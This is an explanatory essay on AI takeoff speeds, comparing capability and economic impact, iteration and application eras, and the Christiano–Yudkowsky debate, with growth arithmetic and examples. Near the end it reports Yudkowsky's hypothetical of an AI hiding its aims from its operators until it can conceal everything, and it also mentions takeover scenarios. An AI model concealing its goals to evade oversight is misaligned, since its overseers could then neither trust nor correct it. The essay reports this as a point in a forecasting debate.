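# Slow takeoff: how AI model improvement and AI deployment overlap, and whether an era of iteration will give way to an era of application

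## What does "slow takeoff" mean?

Slow takeoff is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) will pass human ability through continuous steps, with each step already in use in the economy before the next arrives. Fast takeoff is the rival view that the decisive gains will come so quickly that weaker systems will have had little effect on the world beforehand. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability, or some stated point before it, to far beyond it. The economist Robin Hanson made early arguments for slow takeoff. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano revisited some of them and added his own in a 2018 essay, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

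People on both sides measure speed in different ways, so the same forecast can be slow on one measure but not on another. Part of the difficulty is deciding when to start counting. The usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in its plainest sense means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work humans can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term mainly for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also lists stricter and looser definitions. One requires AI to match the best human professionals in virtually every cognitive task. Another scores systems against the abilities of a well-educated adult, and gives GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, 57 percent.

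The choice can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra suspects that people with the very shortest forecasts often have a weaker kind of AGI in mind. They would date the start of takeoff earlier, and so appear to expect a longer takeoff than they do.

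### Clock time and doubling time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), measured takeoff by the clock. He counted from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI whose cognitive performance substantially exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains. A slow takeoff on his scale lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days. Behind the scale stands a simple ratio:

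growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort and skill that go into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement is defined as the first divided by the second, so the only dispute is about how the two behave. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise during a takeoff and recalcitrance probably to fall. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff looked likely, though he could not rule out a slow one. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on that chapter, contains a step-by-step version of the argument by a writer who does not think it holds.

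Christiano measured takeoff by its effect on world output, which is roughly the combined gross domestic product (GDP) of all countries. By his definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

If output grows by a fraction g each year, then after T years it is (1 + g)^T times its starting level, and it doubles when T = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g). At 3 percent a year, roughly the pace of recent decades, doubling takes 0.693 ÷ 0.0296, or a little over 23 years. Solving the formula for g gives the growth rate that each doubling time requires.

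| World output doubles in | Growth per year | Size after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| about 23 years | 3% | 1.3 times |
| 8 years | about 9% | 2.4 times |
| 4 years | about 19% | 5.7 times |
| 2 years | about 41% | 32 times |
| 1 year | 100% | 1,024 times |

So in the "slow" case, the world economy grows about six times as fast as it does now, on average, for at least four years. This is slow only compared with a case where annual growth jumps to 100 percent without such a period first.

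Tom Davidson proposed a third measure in a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He counted the time from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them, weighting tasks by their economic value in 2020. This period starts well before AGI and depends on what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* that Davidson's estimate is about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Many people, including Alexander, had called forecasts like this "slow takeoff", a name Davidson thinks is wrong. Alexander compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is still too steep to ski. On Bostrom's scale, a year from full automation to superhuman AI is a moderate takeoff.

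### Slow takeoff and early effects

Christiano says that a slow takeoff, as he defines it, means larger effects sooner, which is not what "slow" ordinarily suggests. Suppose that world output first doubles within a single year in 2040. If takeoff is fast, the late 2030s may look fairly ordinary. If it is slow, output has already doubled over an earlier four-year period, and weaker AI systems have transformed a good deal of the world before the strongest ones exist.

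Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the fast view, called this framing "disingenuous". He replied in 2021 that slow-takeoff views usually imply that AI will have its large impact *later*, counting from that year. The impact comes early only relative to when superintelligence comes within reach, and that timing is disputed. In his drawing of the two curves, the slow one starts to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and reaches its own peak afterwards.

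Both men seem to be right, since they hold different things fixed. For a given arrival date of superintelligence, gradual progress means AI has its effects sooner. But when only the starting point is fixed, people who expect gradual progress often expect the whole process to take longer. Planned Obsolescence says in a footnote that people who expect slower takeoff probably also expect the first milestone, AI that fully automates science, to come later. Christiano's definition doesn't require the two to go together. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, weakly expects the opposite in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*. Developers use AI to build better AI throughout a smooth takeoff, but do so seriously only near the end of a sharp one, so the smooth one should take less time.

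Raemon objects mainly to the term itself. For a long time he took "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time, and he fears that policy makers will do the same and conclude that they have decades. He would prefer "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard". "Slow" and "fast" have stuck anyway, and they do no harm as long as readers distinguish the shape of the curve from its date. A slow takeoff could begin next year and be over within a few years.

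### Capability and impact

Bostrom measured takeoff in clock time and Christiano in doublings, but the more important difference is in what they measured. Bostrom timed the growth in what AI systems can do, while Christiano timed the resulting changes in the world. Capability takeoff is the speed at which AI systems' abilities improve, whether or not anyone uses them. Impact takeoff is the speed at which AI's effects on output, work and institutions grow.

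Several time-consuming steps separate the two. Sarma and colleagues divide the path into three stages. First, a system with some capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Then people build that capability into widely used products and workflows. Finally, the capability measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Forecasters often misunderstand one another because they have different stages in mind. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be correct.

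Either kind of takeoff can be fast or slow, which gives four combinations. The whole job of a company accountant can serve as a hypothetical example.

If model improvement and deployment are both fast, the best system in January makes mistakes that a trainee accountant would catch, by summer it outperforms every accountant, and by the end of the year most firms have it doing their accounts.

If capability improves quickly and its impact comes slowly, the same leap happens in the laboratory, but the developer keeps the system for its own use, or auditors refuse to sign off on the accounts it produces. Five years later, firms still do their accounts much as they did before.

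If capability grows slowly but affects work quickly, the system improves a little every year and firms adopt each version within weeks. No single release is dramatic, but after a few years the profession is hardly recognisable.

If AI improvement and deployment are both slow, the system improves a little every year and firms spend decades rebuilding their departments around it. American manufacturing went through something like this with electric power. Productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted it.

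The third combination is the clearest case of slow takeoff, because progress is continuous and anyone can see its effects before the most powerful systems exist. The fourth qualifies only if its effects, though late, still arrive before those systems do. Some observers worry most about the second, in which, as Sarma and colleagues point out, people outside the laboratories would see little of the gains until a developer decided to release something. People disagree about how closely the two speeds are linked. Those who expect capabilities to grow gradually generally expect the economy to follow closely behind, while those who expect a rapid rise think the economy could lag.

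### The dispute over GDP

Christiano's definition is especially useful because somebody could check it against published statistics. Two objections to it have come up repeatedly, and they succeed or fail for different reasons.

AI may be too small a part of the economy to show in total output until very late. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a forum post, splits world output into a part that AI drives and a part that everything else drives. If the AI part grows steadily from a tiny base, it adds almost nothing to the total for years, then comes to dominate it within a short time. The technology improves gradually throughout, but total output appears to jump suddenly, so the takeoff counts as fast by the doubling test.

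A reply in the same discussion, presumably by Christiano because its writer speaks of the doubling definition as his own, gives a numerical example. The example assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then comes when AI output goes from 100 percent of human output to 300 percent, because the total goes from 2 units to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 of a unit. Total output therefore rose from about 1 unit to 2 over those four years. Growth in human output makes that slightly more than a doubling (about 2.2 times, if human output grows at 3 percent a year), so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

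If AI output instead quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling of total output comes earlier. It starts when AI output is half of human output, and takes the total from 1.5 to 3 times human output. In the four years before that, the total grew only about 1.7 times, even with ordinary growth included, so the takeoff counts as fast. On this simple model, a takeoff is fast if AI output grows more than about threefold a year, and the objection holds only above that rate.

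The model leaves out factors that could make takeoff slower or faster. People and AI systems may produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone, and even a modest effect of this kind would slow takeoff significantly. The time needed to build computers and other capital also slows it. But AI labour may go disproportionately into AI research. If half of it did, progress could speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. The reply put the chance of fast takeoff, in the doubling sense, at 40 to 50 percent, up from its writer's earlier estimate of 30 percent. Almost all of that probability was on scenarios quite close to the boundary between slow and fast, with less than 10 percent on really abrupt ones.

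That last detail weakens the definition more than the original objection does, because a small difference in growth can change the classification. Growth of 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent in four successive years multiplies output by 1.94. If output then grows 100 percent in the next year, and no earlier four-year period had doubled it, the takeoff was fast. Growth of 6, 12, 24 and 48 percent multiplies output by 2.18, so the takeoff was slow. People living through these two takeoffs couldn't tell them apart. We learn little from a yes-or-no test if most of our uncertainty is about cases close to the boundary.

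The other objection is political. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, a short post in the same debate, repeats a claim by some sceptics of slow takeoff that governments will stop any AI that is not politically revolutionary from bringing innovation to fields such as housing and medicine. Very strong AI tools could then exist for years without making everybody rich. For example, if an AI system designed cheaper houses but planning law forbade anyone to build them, the designs would not raise output.

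Whether this counts against the definition depends on which takeoff one wants to time. Output is a fair measure of impact takeoff, because if the houses aren't built, the impact hasn't happened and growth figures should show none. But it is a poor measure of capability takeoff, which depends on what AI can do. Much of the disagreement comes from using output to measure both.

There are several other measures, including AI revenue. According to the reply that worked through the tripling example, a slow takeoff is very likely if yearly revenue from AGI reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI transforms the economy; if it reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, much depends on how one values speculative investment in AI. Revenue is easy to follow and shows that someone was willing to pay, but it leaves out whatever a developer does with its own systems internally.

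Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by the pace of physical technology. The baseline is the average rate of advance over the past twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. The question is how many years of progress at that rate the world would make in one calendar year once AI could do all the scientists' intellectual work. Those who hold the classic fast view expect little physical change while AI improves itself in software for some months, then centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or days. Those who hold the slow view expect self-improvement to need automated factories and chip production as well, so that physical signs appear earlier and the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff at all and think AI will make research modestly faster, or merely keep it from slowing down. The measure distinguishes these views well, but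 it would give little warning of a fast takeoff because it would hardly change until the powerful systems already existed.

Sarma and colleagues favour measuring capability by the share of AI research that AI systems carry out and the length of task that a system can complete on its own. They add that the best data on AI's share of research belong to the laboratories, which have reasons to play up AI's contribution. Someone replying to the post on growth asks which statistics would have shown computers replacing typists. Counts of typists, or of the hours that offices spent on typing, would have shown it plainly, but world output would not. Similarly narrow figures may be the best early evidence of how AI is affecting a trade.

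### Two eras, or one

Takeoff refers to speed, while two other terms describe where the gains come from. In an iteration era, most gains come from improving the models. For example, a firm might replace last year's model with this year's, change nothing else, and find that a task that used to fail now succeeds. In an application era, most gains come from building products on models and reorganising work around them. An insurer might keep the same model but start letting it settle routine claims, and move staff to the hard ones. Both terms are descriptive and don't imply a theory.

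One way to tell the eras apart is to ask how much of the benefit expected over the next few years would still come if every developer stopped training new models tomorrow. The world is in an application era if most of it would still come, as firms learned to use the models they already had, and in an iteration era if most of it would be lost.

A slow takeoff requires iteration and application to overlap, with people widely using middling models while developers are still building better ones. If developers perfected the models before the economy adopted them, takeoff would be fast by the doubling test, or close to it, because the weaker systems would have done little before the strongest arrived. The exception is that models might stop improving well short of AGI, and a long application era could then follow without a takeoff.

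So we need evidence on whether AI progress is gradual, both in what the systems can do and in how they affect the economy, and on whether application follows iteration or happens alongside it.

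## Do better models and wider use come one after the other?

The best-known account of AI in successive stages comes from Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and technology investor who once ran Google's business in China. In *The Four Waves of A.I.* (2018), Lee wrote that AI "has moved from the era of discovery to the era of implementation". By discovery he meant research breakthroughs, and he counted only one in the field's sixty years, deep learning, in which networks of simple units learn to recognise patterns from large amounts of data. He thought deep learning had lifted AI onto a new plateau, and that companies and governments were now looking for ways to use it.

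Kai-Fu Lee told IEEE Spectrum that success in AI would now depend on speed, execution, capital and data, because many practitioners already knew the algorithms (*Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*). He expected this to favour China. In November 2018, he told a conference that countries were now racing to implement AI rather than invent it (Barrett, *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race*, 2018).

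The argument only works if breakthroughs stay rare. Lee thought no one knew how to engineer AI that could reason, plan or think across subjects, and he guessed that getting there would take dozens of big breakthroughs. Each system in 2018 worked in a single domain. AlphaGo had beaten the world's best players at the board game Go but couldn't play chess, and a program that had learned to approve loans couldn't choose investments.

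### Discoveries after 2018

Language models soon stopped being limited to single domains. Dario Amodei, who worked on early ones at OpenAI and now heads Anthropic, described the change to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). GPT-1 learned from a small, mostly literary collection of text and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2, released in 2019, learned from a wide range of web pages and began to generalise. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, performing a crude linear regression that nobody had trained it to do.

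Another discovery concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever worked. AlphaGo had already used the method. What came later was the finding that language models, too, improve steadily when developers add it after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei says that scores in mathematics contests, and on a wide range of other tasks, rise with the logarithm of the training:

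score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(amount of training)

The constants a and b depend on the task. Ten times as much training adds b points, whether the developer goes from 1 unit to 10 or from 10 to 100. Progress is then predictable, but each step takes ten times as much training as the one before. Patel pointed out that nobody has published a general law of this kind for reinforcement learning, as researchers had for pre-training, so outsiders have to rely mostly on what the laboratories say.

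Lee had hedged his claim with "for now, at least", and it was about the field's centre of gravity, which leaves room for research to continue. He also expected four waves of applications to run simultaneously, from online recommendations through business data and machine perception to autonomous machines such as driverless cars. He described the same two ages to Project Syndicate and again in *AI Everywhere*. In the latter, written for 2020, he added that only a small percentage of businesses was starting to use AI; implementation had barely begun when the next discoveries arrived.

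Lee later led a company that did go from an era of iteration to an era of application. He founded 01.AI in 2023 to build frontier models, the most capable of their time, according to The Next Web. In December 2024 he again announced a shift from models to applications, this time for 2025, as Sun reported in *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (2024). The following month he said that 01.AI would stop pre-training its largest models and concentrate on smaller, commercially viable ones, TechNode (2025) reported. The company has since stopped building foundation models, the general-purpose kind on which others build products, and now adapts models that other Chinese companies publish. The industry around 01.AI did not make the same shift, because DeepSeek and Alibaba went on training the models that 01.AI now uses.

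### Four stages at different speeds

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the path more finely in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish between new methods, the products that use them, and people's decisions to use those products. Narayanan's slides of the same title list four stages, with an example of each and a way to measure it.

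| Stage | What happens | Example | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop methods that give AI new capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | Companies build products on those methods | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which give some people a tool and others none |
| Early adoption | People and firms begin to use the products | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys |
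| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators |

Any single invention has to go through the stages in order. Nobody could build an AI code editor before language models could write code, or adopt one before someone had built it. But across AI as a whole, the stages can overlap. While a hospital rewrites its rules to allow for a model from two years ago, a software company can be building a product on this year's model, and the model's developer can be training next year's.

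In *Lab vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts commentary, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman reads the essay as making a stronger claim, that later stages depend on earlier ones, which can themselves advance only through feedback from later ones. Narayanan's slides support this reading, since they include a feedback loop between adoption and innovation. If that claim is right, invention cannot get far ahead of use, because it would soon lack the feedback it needs to continue.

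Narayanan and Kapoor do see the industry's emphasis changing. In 2025 their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, described GPT-5 as a particularly good example of developers turning from models to products. OpenAI already had "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, but almost a year after their release fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. GPT-5 came with a switcher that chose a model automatically, and the use of thinking models rose sharply, so much of the gain came from a change in the product.

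OpenAI also sends engineers to customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere, where they help give farmers personalised advice on pesticides. So one company is inventing models, building products and helping customers adopt them in the same year. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to be slow even if capabilities rise quickly, so their forecast doesn't depend on models plateauing.

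### The plateau claim of 2026

Some commentators think that models have already plateaued. *Foundation Models Plateau, Applications Take Off*, a blog post from April 2026, contrasts the leap from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the much smaller one that reviewers perceived between GPT-4 and GPT-5. As evidence of where companies were putting their effort, it notes that OpenAI had appointed a separate chief executive for applications and that Anthropic had bought a Super Bowl advertisement.

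The post's main example is Cursor, a code editor that runs on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. According to the post, Cursor's maker reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025 with about 150 employees, while OpenAI had 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion and about 4,500 employees. That is about $6.7 million per employee against $2.9 million. The figures are second-hand, and they compare one company's recent revenue, scaled up to a full year, with another's revenue for the whole year. The comparison also leaves out what Cursor's maker pays for the models. That money goes to the companies that train them, so a successful application helps fund further iteration.

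The evidence of a plateau was also quickly out of date. In the same month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which broadly outperformed a Claude model only two months old, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. One disappointing release is weak evidence of a trend, and Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against inferring one from GPT-5. The blog post may still be right about what ordinary users notice. People can probably tell a very good model from an excellent one when they need a program debugged, but not when they need a polite email.

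Even the post leaves room for the two eras to overlap. It concedes that adding data and computing power still works, with diminishing returns, and it predicts that model companies will have to make applications too, much as Apple makes its own chips, operating systems and apps. Such companies would be in both eras at once. The post ends with developers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to write plugins for the next Claude Code, a loop that hardly fits the idea of one era replacing another.

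### How use feeds the next model

One way that use improves models is by funding their training. If every gain of b points takes ten times as much training, a developer needs funding that grows quickly, and customers provide some of it. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue went from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025, and that the company added a few billion more in January 2026. He expected this growth to slow because the economy is only so large.

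Some laboratories still spend more than they earn from sales. *Foundation Models Plateau, Applications Take Off* cites a report that OpenAI lost roughly $9 billion in 2025. Investors make up the difference, largely because they expect more customers later, so even a company that loses money needs people to use its models. This dependence is economic, since a developer with enough capital could train several generations of models without selling any. But Lee said that only a handful of companies had balance sheets that could still justify building models from scratch, and 01.AI was not one of them.

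Developers also learn what to fix from how people use their models. For example, a firm might ask an AI system to reconcile its invoices and find that it fails whenever a supplier changes its name mid-year. The firm complains, or the developer sees the failure in records it has permission to examine. Engineers turn the failure into a practice task with an answer a computer can check, and the next model trains on many tasks of that kind. The new model handles changed names, so the firm gives it harder accounts, and it fails in a new way.

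Laboratory testing misses many such failures. Newman quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on a tool that the health-software company Epic made to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The designers could have learned this only by trying the tool in hospitals, so deployment was in effect part of development.

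How much developers need this feedback is disputed. Newman compares two systems to show how much the need can vary. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could generate all the experience it needed by playing against itself, and after three hours it was better at chess than any human. Waymo's driverless cars need experience in real traffic. They go back some twenty years, but when Newman wrote, they still could not offer rides in snow or on freeways because the company tests each stage in painstaking field trials.

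Learning most office work takes more real-world practice than learning chess, but less than learning to drive in traffic. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra raised the possibility that AI could learn mainly from games, code, simulations and use inside the developer's own company, then transfer its skill to messier work. Narayanan replied that much of the learning would have to happen "within real organizations doing real tasks". He agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or very convincing simulations, would count against his view.

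According to Amodei, developers began reinforcement learning with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. Patel mentioned companies that build practice environments in which models learn to use office software, and wondered why anyone would need such environments if models could soon learn on the job. Amodei answered that Anthropic wants enough variety for the model to generalise to tasks it has never practised, as GPT-2 did with house prices, rather than to teach every skill separately. If this works as well as he hopes, developers will need fewer examples from customers, which will weaken one of the links between use and improvement.

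Narayanan also pointed out that errors matter more in some jobs than in others. Tools that research a question and write a report had proved more useful than agents that go shopping, because a poor paragraph does the user less harm than a wrong purchase. Developers can therefore release a report-writer early and improve it while people use it, but a shopping agent has to be reliable before many people will let it spend their money. But much of what an organisation knows is secret or unwritten, and wider use of AI won't automatically turn it into training data.

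### Price per token and price per task

Falling prices also make the eras overlap. While developers train a new model, the previous one's abilities become cheap enough for uses that were previously too expensive. Sun reports that Lee claimed in late 2024 that good models had become affordable enough for AI-first applications to flourish. However, whether AI is getting cheaper depends on how its price is measured.

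Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The customer wants a finished task. If failures are easy to spot and each attempt is independent, then on average:

cost per finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Newer models often use many more tokens because they reason at length, call other programs and check their work. Three hypothetical models show how the measures can give different results.

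| | Last year's best model | This year's best model | This year's small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 | $0.50 |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.01 |
| Success rate | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Cost per finished task | $0.40 | $0.50 | $0.02 |

At the frontier, the price per token has fallen by 80 percent, yet a finished task costs 25 percent more. Someone who accepts last year's success rate can use the small model and pay 95 percent less. An analyst could truthfully report any of these changes as the trend in AI prices.

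The costs change again if a person has to check each attempt, at, say, $5 of their time. A finished task then costs $10.40 with last year's best model, $10.02 with the small one and $6.75 with this year's best. The small model saves almost nothing over last year's best because checking accounts for nearly all of the cost. Lower prices alone can spread the use of existing abilities where checking is easy, as with sorting customer messages. But if checking is slow and expensive, as with legal advice, customers have good reason to wait for a better model, so wider use depends on further model improvement.

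Cheap models can also weaken the link between revenue and training. The Next Web attributes 01.AI's retreat to DeepSeek, whose freely downloadable models made training new ones uneconomical. Customers benefited immediately, but companies that had hoped to sell similar models had less reason to train another.

### From coding model to the laboratory's own code

Coding tools combine these links. Programming suits language models unusually well because a computer can check much of the work by running the code. Amodei says he is very confident about tasks that can be checked this way, and a little less confident about writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

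A model that can write code is an invention in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. To turn it into a product, a company adds a scaffold, the layer of code, prompts and tools that lets the model read files, run programs and respond to errors. Claude Code, a scaffold for Anthropic's models, went on general release in May 2025. Individual programmers and start-ups soon adopted it. Amodei says large companies adopted it many months later because their legal and security departments had to approve it first.

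The programmers who use such a tool pay for it and run into failures that the developer can study. Anthropic's own engineers use it too, including those who build the next Claude. In this one field, the company that invents the model also makes the product, is among its first users, and has reorganised its work around it. At least inside the laboratory, then, there is no gap between the iteration era and the application era.

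Amodei told Patel that he had predicted AI would write 90 percent of lines of code within three to six months, and that this had come true at Anthropic and at some of its customers. Anthropic later reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean a decline, because lines written and code merged are different quantities. Both figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude.

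Such shares are a poor measure of productivity. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines of code a day. If she now writes 10 and AI writes 90, output is unchanged. If she still writes 100 and AI adds 900, output is ten times what it was. AI's share is 90 percent in both cases. The share also doesn't measure how long she spent giving instructions and checking the results, or whether anybody needed the extra code.

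Amodei himself calls the share of lines "a very weak criterion". He places four stages beyond it: AI writing all the code; AI doing 90 percent of a software engineer's whole job, including testing, setting up computers and writing memos; AI doing all of the job as it exists today; and a 90 percent fall in the demand for engineers. Each stage is a long way from the one before it. Patel observed that compilers, which translate human-readable code into machine instructions, already write all the lines that a computer runs, though nobody concludes from this that compilers do all the programming.

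In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900, but the headline left out a lot. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues looked into the claim in *AI as Normal Technology*. Google said in its account that the prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines" long, but did not say how many attempts went into it or exactly what would have counted as human help. Google had not released the code, so outsiders couldn't check whether the agents had copied one of the many student operating systems on the web. The five still accepted the demonstration as further evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

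It is well established that AI laboratories use their products to build the successors. It is much harder to know how much sooner the successors arrive because of this, and we can't work it out from the share of lines of code that AI writes.

### Ability before general use

Developers sometimes hold back a finished model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) reported in April that only Project Glasswing, a consortium of technology companies, would get Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic found the model "strikingly capable" at discovering and exploiting weaknesses in existing software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic announced no plans to sell the model and had never before published a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for a model it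 wasn't selling.

The consortium was supposed to repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic later admitted more partners, many of which maintain code that other organisations and governments rely on. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

General release came sooner than the first announcement suggested. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards against hacking and questions about sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) put the time between the announcement and this release at less than three months. Anthropic released a companion model, Mythos 5, without some of those safeguards, but only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

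OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra in September. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it described Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI began a general rollout within days, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full cyber capabilities.

For hacking, then, general use came after ability because the developers chose to delay it. For everything else these models do, the delay was short or absent. In June, a member of the public could use Fable 5 for spreadsheets but not to break into a power company. Whether such a model is in use therefore depends on the task and the user.

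During the restricted phase, members of Project Glasswing were already applying Mythos Preview to software that millions of people depend on, so it was affecting the world before the public could try it. But the restriction lasted a few months, about as long as the gap between Mythos Preview and the Claude model before it, so the public was roughly one model behind the frontier during that time.

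A lag of one model between what a company has and what it releases is small and compatible with slow takeoff. The lag would matter far more if a company kept several generations to itself and used them mostly to build the next one. Cotra, who worries about this, asked Narayanan what he would think if internal company records showed AI systems leading teams, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

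## Why might capabilities rise without a sudden jump?

Withholding the newest model for a few months matters little if it is only slightly better than the last one. Christiano's 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, gives the best-known reasons to expect such small steps. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson had argued for gradual progress ten years earlier, but he thought AI would start out as uploaded human brains. Christiano has a less unusual premise. He expects people to build AI much as they build other technologies, with many firms competing and a worse version before each better one.

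In September 2021 Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage, and he and Christiano then argued about it online for two hours. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), contains an objection to each premise of the argument.

### A slightly weaker system

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that this worse one would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as the better one. If both claims are right, takeoff will be slow in his sense.

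Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors, but he argues that similar designs can have very different effects. The first nuclear pile was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, yet nuclear experiments up to then had produced very little net power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but these were not aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of its speed. He also says that nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

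The nuclear example has simple mathematics behind it. Each atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. If each splitting causes k more on average, then after n rounds the number of splittings per round is:

N = N₀ × kⁿ

Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 splittings. After 10,000 rounds, practically none remain if k = 0.999, but there are about 22 million if k = 1.001. A 0.2 percent change in k determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away.

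The comparison with AI holds only if each AI improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Even then, crossing the threshold doesn't have to cause a sudden jump. After 100 rounds at k = 1.001, the 1,000 splittings have become only 1,105. Rounds in a pile are so short that growth is still fast, but a round of AI research might take months.

Thresholds also occur in ordinary work. If a job has 100 steps and a mistake in any step ruins the whole, a system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes 0.6 percent of such jobs. At 99 percent it finishes 37 percent, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 90 percent. Its reliability on each step rises smoothly, but customers see a useless product become a good one. Whether they anticipate the change depends on how many versions the developer releases in between.

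Christiano answered by comparing what systems can do, leaving aside how people build them. He argued that if some prototype could turn itself into a superintelligence in a day, then a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, so the earlier system would have been the one to take off. This would meet the objection if it were true, but Yudkowsky disputes it, since the earlier system may not be able to turn itself into a superintelligence at all.

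The hardest of Yudkowsky's examples for Christiano to answer is an AI that wants to hide its aims. If it expects to conceal only 95 percent of what its actions mean, it has good reason to do nothing, because its operators would catch it. Once it is certain it can conceal everything, it can act. Its behaviour then changes suddenly, even though its ability to hide improved gradually. AI systems may not have such aims, but if they do, gradual progress in capability won't guarantee gradual impact.

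### Competition for easy gains

Christiano's economic argument is that investors wouldn't pass up the chance to profit from less powerful AI. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that amount would probably have paid for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and its owner would have made enormous profits in those six months. Someone would therefore have built the weaker system first. More generally, when returns are high, many firms invest and take the easy large gains early, so later progress comes in smaller steps.

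He thinks this also explains why AlphaGo seemed so sudden. Individual programmers had written the best Go programs until a large laboratory, DeepMind, started working on the problem. The jump was worth perhaps a few years of ordinary progress, and such jumps become harder once a field is full of well-funded teams. In 2021 he estimated that about $10 billion a year was spent on AI research and about $100 billion a year on hardware research. He expected spending to be more like trillions by the time AI was automating its own research.

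Yudkowsky replied that money often goes to the wrong place. Many firms were investing billions in better software when a team of about 15 people built AlphaGo, but none of them was trying to build the same thing with comparable computing power. Similarly, the Wright brothers accounted for a tiny part of all spending on travelling machines. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's idea that innovators need to believe in secrets, meaning truths that people could discover but mostly haven't. Christiano's argument requires the path to AGI to contain no large secrets, so investors must know which approach will pay off and many of them must already be pursuing it.

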